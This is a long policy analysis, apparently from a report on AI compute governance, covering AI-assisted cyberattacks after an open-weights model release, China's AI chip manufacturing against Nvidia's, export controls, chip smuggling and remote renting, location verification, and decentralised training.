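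AI probably contributed to the rise in disclosures, because by then defenders had spent six months searching for flaws with restricted models and anyone could have spent two months doing so with GLM-5.3. But the rise doesn't show which models found the flaws, or how many of the flaws criminals used. People usually disclose flaws to get them fixed, so the rise may be a sign of successful defence. The Binance theft is also weak evidence because, as Lambert notes, cryptocurrency firms have a long history of being robbed. There is more direct evidence of AI in attacks from August. Researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, before GLM-5.3's weights were public.

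Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for more than a month, and Lambert saw little sign of the disaster some people had predicted if criminals got a model like Mythos Preview. Lambert thought a leak would have caused more incidents, but would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

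After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this view but was "nervous about it", and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly and turbulent change in how the whole industry maintains software. Lambert also gave more credit to people who had warned of a new era of instability without predicting catastrophe. Lambert said of the Firefox experiment that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

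Lambert's original argument has a weakness unrelated to the October events. A quiet September can't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had used the months in between to find thousands of flaws. Glasswing's success would explain why little visible harm followed GLM-5.3's release, but so would the danger having been exaggerated all along. A month or two is too short to tell the two explanations apart, because criminals need time to adopt new tools, as Baker's remark about poor-quality malware suggests.

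### Why software may be an easier case

According to a commentary on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems. The events of 2026 are better evidence for doing more to secure systems than for doing less to restrict models. Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't stop the capability from spreading, but their restrictions gave defenders almost five months to prepare systems for the attacks.

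That delay depended on circumstances that may not recur. Anthropic noticed what its model could do before selling it, and gave up revenue to restrict it. Software owners can also find flaws with the same tools attackers use, and can send repairs to millions of machines within weeks. There is no comparable defense against a model that helps someone design a pathogen, because understanding the pathogen better doesn't make anyone immune, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a browser update.

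The lag may also differ for other capabilities, and AISI cautions against applying its results to them. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Skills that someone has to test in a laboratory are harder to train this way and may take open developers longer to reproduce. Governments might therefore have more than five months to prepare for a biological capability, but they would need much more time than that.

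## Who can make AI chips, and how soon others might

Anyone could copy GLM-5.3's weights once Z.ai had published them, but running them requires chips, which are much harder to copy. To make its own AI chips, a country has to master several manufacturing steps, and only a handful of companies work at the leading edge of each. China is trying to replace all of those companies with its own.

### Four difficult steps

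An AI chip is a package that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and thousands of tiny wires in a layer underneath connect them to high-bandwidth memory.

ASML's lithography machines produce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma at about 200,000°C. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light on the silicon. A newcomer needs a powerful, reliable light source and optics as good as those ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but its technology produced no commercial chips until 2019. A second company might need less than 18 years because it would know that the method works.

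Factories without EUV machines can use older ones that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To make circuits finer than these machines can print in one pass, a factory prints a single layer in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error.

Fabrication is difficult even with the right machines, because one defect can ruin a die. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is

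Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example in its September 2026 study of Huawei. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone-sized dies (137 mm²) working, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. A factory can therefore be good enough for phones long before it is good enough for large AI chips.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel all make advanced chips with EUV. China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV machines, and its progress suggests roughly how long a newcomer takes without them. It began shipping 7-nanometre-generation chips in about 2022. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) found that SMIC was still using a version of that process four years later, though a much denser one.

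To make high-bandwidth memory, a company thins ordinary memory dies to a few hundredths of a millimetre, stacks them and runs wires vertically through the stack. A newcomer to this memory needs a large existing memory business and stacking equipment, some of which is under American export controls. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already has such a business. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and will devote 100,000 a month by the end of 2028. On those estimates, even an established memory maker needs about three years to go from very small to large volumes. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is also still two generations behind the best.

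Advanced packaging, the last step, joins the logic and the memory. TSMC leads here too, but this is China's strongest step, because companies such as JCET have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. The export controls also don't cover most of the tools for bonding dies on top of each other. Huawei plans to use such bonding to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with a phone chip in 2026 and doesn't expect to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030.

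### More designers, the same factories

Chips designed by Google, Amazon and AMD are weakening Nvidia's hold on the market, but TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and they use memory from the same three suppliers as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 52% in 2026 to 44% in 2027. The rest goes to other designers, whom governments can still reach through TSMC and the memory makers.

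New factories matter more to governments than new chip designers, but only if the factories don't depend on the same equipment as existing ones. An advanced plant in Arizona or Japan makes the world less dependent on Taiwan, but its EUV machines still come from ASML.

In China, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce supplies. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the others expand. Additional designers will not raise China's chip output much until the factories and memory plants can produce more.

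Huawei's chips show how losing access to a good factory limits a good designer. Many of the logic dies in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, came from TSMC. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the American controls by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei shrank each of its two logic dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm². At the defect rate in the earlier example, that change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but it also reduced performance. On Epoch AI's measure, a 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 only about half of one, although the 950 can handle newer, less precise number formats that the 910C can't.

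### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. The Ascend 950 can do about a seventh as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's B300. Multiplying the two ratios gives

(1.5 / 6) × (1 / 7) = 1 / 28

Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The full study, which counts each type of chip separately, estimates 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, or 26 times as much. Even at the extremes of the study's uncertainty range, Huawei produces only 6% as much as Nvidia.

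Memory speed matters as well as peak arithmetic, because how fast a model writes an answer often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. The better version of the 950 reads at half the B300's rate. If that version costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as the B300. Huawei's newest design links 8,192 chips into a single system, compared with 72 for Nvidia. But distant chips in such a system have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows them down. Nvidia's software is also more mature, which widens the gap in practice.

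Much of Huawei's output in 2026 also depends on memory that it can't count on in later years.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, which Chinese companies can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

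Chinese companies built up the stockpile of about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on this memory took effect. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the press had reported the planned controls six months before the government imposed them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Huawei's output would be far smaller if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into how much usable memory each has and how much computing power each gets from a gigabyte.

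2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028 CXMT's expansion will have relieved much of the memory shortage, but Nvidia's chips will have pulled further ahead, so Huawei would still produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

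Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will stay around four years behind until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. The full study puts the performance lag at three to four years, mainly because SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC and probably won't narrow that gap by the end of the decade. The first Ascend chip to roughly match the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, is due in late 2028. In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster roadmap, with a sevenfold improvement over two generations rather than the fourfold one assumed in the full study. Somala and Bye took this into account and still expect a four-year lag.

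### Signs that China could move faster

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. People Reuters interviewed about China's project to build them were a little more hopeful. In early 2025, a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype that fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December it was generating EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants it to produce a working chip by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team has struggled most with the optics. It also takes some parts from old ASML machines, which would make it hard to build many machines this way.

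In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with hundreds of watts in ASML's production machines. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that South Korean experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

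China's progress with the older DUV technology may matter sooner. Chinese companies began limited production of the most capable kind of DUV machine in July, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). SMIC makes its AI chips with imported machines of this class, so domestic ones would give it a fallback if foreign suppliers stopped selling or servicing theirs. Chinese companies now make only five a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

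SMIC has done better than many people expected with the machines it has. STEEL Team and colleagues found that its latest process matches the density of TSMC's N6, a late 7-nanometre-generation process, without using EUV. Yields are harder to establish. Rhodium Group cites a *Financial Times* report from early 2025 that SMIC had doubled the yield on its Ascend production line to 40% in a year. That figure is old and comes from anonymous sources, but it suggests that experience can add a lot of output without new machines.

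Huawei's statements about memory deserve more caution. In September 2025 it promised to ship the 950PR with its own high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Epoch AI thinks the chip shipped with something closer to ordinary low-power memory, because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be high-bandwidth memory, and because the chip's memory bandwidth is half that of the older 910C.

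Analysts disagree most about software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's programming tools years behind Nvidia's. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call the tools mature after testing an Ascend 950PR, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. They may well be right, but that need not change the overall forecast much, because better software gets more work out of each chip but can't make up for a 26-fold gap in production.

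Elon Musk has made the boldest prediction, that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. Yew and Wen (2026), who quote him in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. Cheap power lets China run inefficient chips, but it has too few chips of any kind. Musk's forecast becomes more plausible in the 2030s if China succeeds in developing its own lithography machines while American data centres are still waiting for grid connections.

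### Chinese chips at work

One of China's largest AI data centres, built by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, gives a rough check on these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate how much power its computing equipment could use. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they calculated how much heat each building could remove, based on the type, size and number of its cooling units. They left out one zone whose buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. The four remaining buildings had enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

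Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were in use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in the images where fans were turning. Three of the four appeared to be running. To estimate which chips were inside, they matched the buildings' opening dates with Huawei's chip sales four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

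The estimate for Horinger's chips relies partly on Epoch AI's sales figures, so it isn't a fully independent test of them. It does show that Huawei can put more than 100,000 chips on one site. Training many well-known models took far less computing power than that site could supply in a few months.

Chinese chips are also running popular models. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to DeepSeek, with prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens, the model typically began its answer in 0.28 seconds and then produced 138 tokens a second (凤凰网, *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量*, 2026). That is fast enough for a commercial service, but we can't tell from the speeds how many chips it takes or what it costs.

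Training on Chinese chips has proved harder. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible. Even if Chinese chips never suit the largest training runs, a company that uses them to serve customers can save its Nvidia chips for training.

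### Do export controls create a rival industry?

Critics of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to build its own chips and a market for them. According to Techzine's *How close is China’s EUV project to eliminating ASML’s monopoly?*, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that the restrictions would force China to develop the technology itself. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that his company had "largely conceded" the Chinese AI chip market to Huawei, according to GDN Online. Sales in that market pay for Huawei's next generation of chips. Huawei's customers also help improve the chips, because developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix faults in Huawei's software.

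Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to be self-sufficient anyway. Its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic chips in 2015, years before the main controls. One person involved in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that China wants the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains", and a steady supply of Nvidia chips would hardly have changed that aim. People with knowledge of the project also said the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and held back Huawei's production. The Council on Foreign Relations argues for keeping the controls because of the growing gap in chip performance, which it expects to reach 17 times by 2027. Even Just Security, which argues that America relies too heavily on chokepoints, accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays.

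Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls, but the two sides are partly talking about different controls. Banning sales of finished chips gives Huawei customers, while banning sales of lithography machines and memory limits how many chips it can make for them. Huawei is currently short of memory rather than buyers, so extra demand adds little to its output. Once CXMT and the Chinese toolmakers have expanded, the same demand will pay for much faster growth, and the critics' argument will be stronger.

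The controls on equipment also have gaps. Rhodium Group wrote in early 2025 that Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already installed in Chinese factories, although American companies had to withdraw their engineers. The Japanese and Dutch companies argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and they would no longer be able to see what the factories were doing. Rhodium Group thought this gap undermined the whole strategy, because every month of foreign support helps SMIC improve its yields.

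### The chokepoints China holds

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of materials. In December 2024, just after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, Beijing barred most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these materials. China restricted certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened those restrictions in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

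After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade deal, China suspended the October measures and the ban on the three metals for about a year. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by two months. The rare earth suspension now ends on 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and the metals suspension ends on 27 January. A separate ban on supplying the American military never lapsed. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the latest extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". Short extensions also let China keep threatening to reimpose the controls while the two governments negotiate.

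China has therefore gained more bargaining power from these materials by threatening to withhold them than by cutting them off for good. The threat weakens each time it leads another country to open a mine or refinery. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths, so they can probably replace Chinese refineries sooner than China can replace ASML, though this will still take years. Until then, an American government that tightens controls on chipmaking equipment must consider that Beijing may let the suspensions end.

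## Keeping sight of chips and training runs

China's own factories supply only part of the computing power its companies use. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a *South China Morning Post* report, the think tank IFP projected in October that American-designed chips would provide about 65% of that computing power in 2027. Some of these chips reach China legally, smugglers bring in others, and Chinese companies rent more in foreign data centres.

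Officials can count new chips fairly easily because a few plants make nearly all of them. But a server containing those chips fits in a crate, and once sold it can pass through several owners and countries. According to *The Closing Window*, tracking new production is much easier than finding chips already in circulation. A government therefore can't use production controls to determine who is able to train a powerful model unless it can also find the finished chips.

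### Smuggling

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so including them would raise the total in H100 equivalents. The total is well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025, but it is within Epoch's range and covers most of an extra year.

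Smugglers don't report their shipments, so researchers have to rely on the records that buyers and shippers leave behind. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registrations. These pointed to purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. Careful buyers may leave no records, so the documented cases are a minimum, and estimates of the total depend on assumptions about buyers who weren't detected.

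Court cases provide firmer evidence, but about fewer chips. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent, Epoch AI's median estimate of the stock would be worth about $16.5 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a much larger trade, in which a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of these servers on to China and set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

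Smuggling and renting can involve the same company. The nominally Singaporean firm Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and American officials suspect it of smuggling some into China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls, reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Rhodium Group notes that the department acted only after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed executive made the case public. The government evidently had enough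 information to act months earlier.

### Rented machines

A Chinese company can train a model over the internet on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. Maps of computing power that put China's share at about 10% of the world's total, such as the one Bogaart and colleagues describe, count chips where they are installed, so these chips are included in Malaysia's share.

IFP tried to count by user instead. Its estimates, as ServerNews gives them, cover Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

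| Millions of H100-equivalents | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to foreign data centres | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| All compute available to Chinese users | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Remote access as a share of the total | 22% | 32% |

Renting accounts for 1.8 million of the 4.2 million units of projected growth. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Applying that share to IFP's 2026 total would leave a little over a million smuggled H100-equivalents, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. This agreement gives the estimates some support but doesn't confirm them, because the researchers may share sources and could count a company like Megaspeed under either smuggling or renting. IFP also campaigns for tighter controls, and its projection for 2027 predates the rule the United States issued in November.

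Until then, renting was legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in January 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014. Chinese companies couldn't get around the chip controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary, however. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports BIS guidance from May confirming that any company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence since 2023, wherever it takes delivery. But such a subsidiary could rent the same chips from another company nearby without a licence.

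Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap. By August, an American agency was mapping how Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What changed in November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The rule's limit of about 760 H100s per data centre for Chinese customers applies only if the chip supplier knows that the centre will exceed it.

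According to Morrison Foerster, several provisions make this limit harder to avoid. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for local customers can't freely use them for Chinese customers instead. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

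The limit is low compared with the trade it targets. Operators would need nearly 3,700 separate data centres to supply the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in IFP's projection without exceeding the limit. If companies obey the rule and BIS grants few licences, large-scale renting should shrink considerably.

Enforcing it depends on knowing who the customer is. American export law treats a supplier as knowing a fact if it was aware that the fact was highly probable. This discourages deliberate ignorance, but several layers of ownership can separate a customer from its Chinese parent company. Ansari considers checks on customers' identity and ownership technically straightforward for a single cloud provider. Coordinating checks across providers is harder, since a customer refused by one can try others, and no provider can see the customer's total use.

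Suppliers had begun to adjust before the rule. Nvidia set a 51% non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). The same article reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million, which could reflect tighter supply, growing demand or both. A week later, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new rule, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

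Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States closed off remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, its lead in computing power in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. Rhodium Group thinks a compromise is more likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree with one another. The agency changed its 17-year-old position with one rule, so it could also change it back. Congress could make the change more durable by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which Nanos and colleagues still listed as forthcoming in December.

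### Lawful sales and small owners

Many chips that governments lose track of will have been sold legally. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on selling the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. ServerNews reports that exporters must show the sales don't come at the expense of American buyers, and that Chinese customers must adopt compliance procedures. These conditions give officials a record of the first buyer, but they help much less with finding the chips three years later, when the buyer has replaced and resold them.

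Outside China, universities, start-ups and small cloud companies can buy AI chips without having to tell anyone how they use them, and data centres resell older equipment when they upgrade. *The Closing Window* expects the number of chips outside large data centres to grow unless governments intervene, and warns that widespread ownership might be effectively irreversible.

For the gravest risks, the number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Suppose a country has ten million H100s and knows from its register where 99.9% of them are. Someone who brought the other ten thousand together could use them to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

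Such a register would be more than adequate for many other purposes. A government can tolerate thousands of missing chips if it wants to preserve a national lead in computing power or know which companies are training frontier models. The stricter requirement applies to a treaty under which rival states agree not to train certain models at all. Each state would have to convince the others that it had no large hidden stock of chips, including at military sites where it might refuse to admit inspectors.

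### Asking a chip where it is

Location verification would let officials check on a chip after its sale without sending anyone to look. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

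distance ≤ speed of signal × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If a chip supposedly in Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can be no more than 750 kilometres away, even if the signal travels at the vacuum speed. The nearest part of mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be in mainland China.

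An owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Indirect internet routes and network equipment also add delay, so a chip may seem farther away than it is. With trusted servers nearby, the method can usually establish the country or region but not the building. That is accurate enough to reveal whether a shipment to Malaysia has moved to China. The method would also have made dummy servers useless, since an empty box has no key to answer with.

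A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond to a location check, and officials have to decide whether it has broken down, gone into storage or left the country. Someone who extracts the chip's secret key could use another machine to respond in its place. Even an accurate response shows only where the chip is. A Chinese company could rent the chip remotely from Shenzhen without changing its location, and the check can't distinguish AI training from weather forecasting. Location verification therefore helps against smuggling but does almost nothing about remote access.

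The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips for export within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would also have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. Morrison Foerster lists no such requirement among the changes in the November 2026 rule.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" and back doors into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. A location check doesn't need the power to disable a chip, but any new channel for communicating with the chip gives attackers something else to probe. Manufacturers also worry about losing sales, since foreign buyers may prefer a supplier whose products don't report to a server that the US government trusts. A few days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the H20, a chip designed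 for the Chinese market, contained kill switches or back doors.

In December 2025, Nvidia was reported to have developed optional software that could show which country a chip was in. This makes it hard to argue that checking chips' locations is impractical. Whether the check should be compulsory is still an open question, but smugglers are unlikely to opt in.

The strength of the privacy objection depends mainly on which chips the requirement covers. A cloud company with 50,000 processors reveals little by confirming which country they are in, and the authorities usually know already. If the requirement covered gaming cards, it would create a record of where private individuals keep their computers. Civil liberties groups have reason to fear that a government would later ask for more, such as what the chip is running. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by checking only data-centre chips and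 asking only which country they are in, but the requirement would then not cover the many small owners of consumer hardware.

### Does a large training run need one building?

The operator of a large data centre can notice a training run without reading the customer's data. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long, for billing. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody in those tests was trying to disguise the work. Electricity use alone is a weaker signal because a climate simulation can look much the same, and no published study has measured how often such a method would raise a false alarm.

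A training run is easier to keep sight of if it stays in one place, and until recently it more or less had to. In conventional training, the chips combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, before any of them can begin the next. For a network with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, the adjustments come to about 20 gigabytes per step. Cables inside a data centre can move this almost at once, while an internet connection of one gigabit a second would take 160 seconds.

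DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this traffic. Several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model, on different data, for hundreds of steps. They then share only the total change in their weights, average the changes, update every copy and repeat the process. Sharing once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, and compressing the updates cuts it further. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less efficient, and the groups may have to wait for the slowest. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets the groups train more independently so that a failure in one doesn't hold up the rest.

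Training over the public internet remains small by frontier standards. The table uses the rule of six operations per weight per token for the first two models and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

| Model | How its developers trained it | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), 10 billion weights | Over the internet, on three continents | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026), 72 billion weights | Over the internet, on contributors' machines | About 5 × 10²³ |
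| Grok 4 (2025) | In xAI's own data centre | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Grok 4 took about a thousand times as many operations as Covenant-72B, and it is the older model. Epoch AI found the same thousandfold gap when it reviewed decentralised training in late 2025. It also found that such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in

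ln(1,000) / ln(20 / 5) ≈ 5 years

Extrapolating the growth of decentralised training runs to the frontier is risky. Tiny runs can grow quickly by recruiting a few dozen more machines, but matching a frontier developer would take hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips whose owners have other uses for them. Contributors also need a reason to take part, and organisers have to detect faulty or malicious updates. Falling training costs are a bigger worry than the chance that decentralised projects will catch up, because a run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year even if they never do.

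The same methods have very different effects depending on who owns the chips. Google, Microsoft and other large companies link their own data centres because no single site can get enough electricity. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. A regulator can no longer judge the size of such a run from one building's power supply, but a single company still controls all the machines, holds the records and is responsible for the result. Rivals that use the technique still need chips. If anything, it helps the leaders most, because it removes a limit on the size of their runs.

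When many small owners pool their chips, no single operator sees the whole run. If this became practical at dangerous scales, rules that require only large clusters to register would miss some of the training they were meant to cover. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments could respond by registering smaller clusters, which it acknowledges would be more intrusive, or by having intelligence agencies look for such projects. Public projects are easier to find, because somebody has to recruit the contributors, distribute the software and combine the updates. Prime Intellect, the investor-backed company that organised INTELLECT-1, announced the run before it began.

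## Whether frontier development stays in few hands

Volunteers can train a model over the internet, but the companies that make the best models spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Most of the chokepoints described so far are weakening or at best holding, but the small number of companies able to produce the most capable models may be one that is tightening.

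### Who has the compute

Epoch AI puts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025. OpenAI may have been slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the estimates for the two overlap.

| Developer | Compute in late 2025 | Spending on compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100-equivalents | About $50 billion planned for 2026, triple the 2025 figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million | No separate estimate |
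| Meta | Probably not the largest | No separate estimate |
| Anthropic | Well below OpenAI | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | Probably fifth | No separate estimate |

Google and Meta also use their chips for other AI products, and Google rents many out, so outsiders can only guess how many go to their frontier laboratories.

The leading AI companies' spending is growing faster than the supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Unless they are paying much more for each chip, their share of the total must be rising. Epoch AI also thinks the two companies are growing faster than the industry, though it has too little data to establish a reliable trend. It points out that frontier laboratories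 still don't use most of the world's AI compute, so a rich newcomer could in principle rent capacity from someone else.

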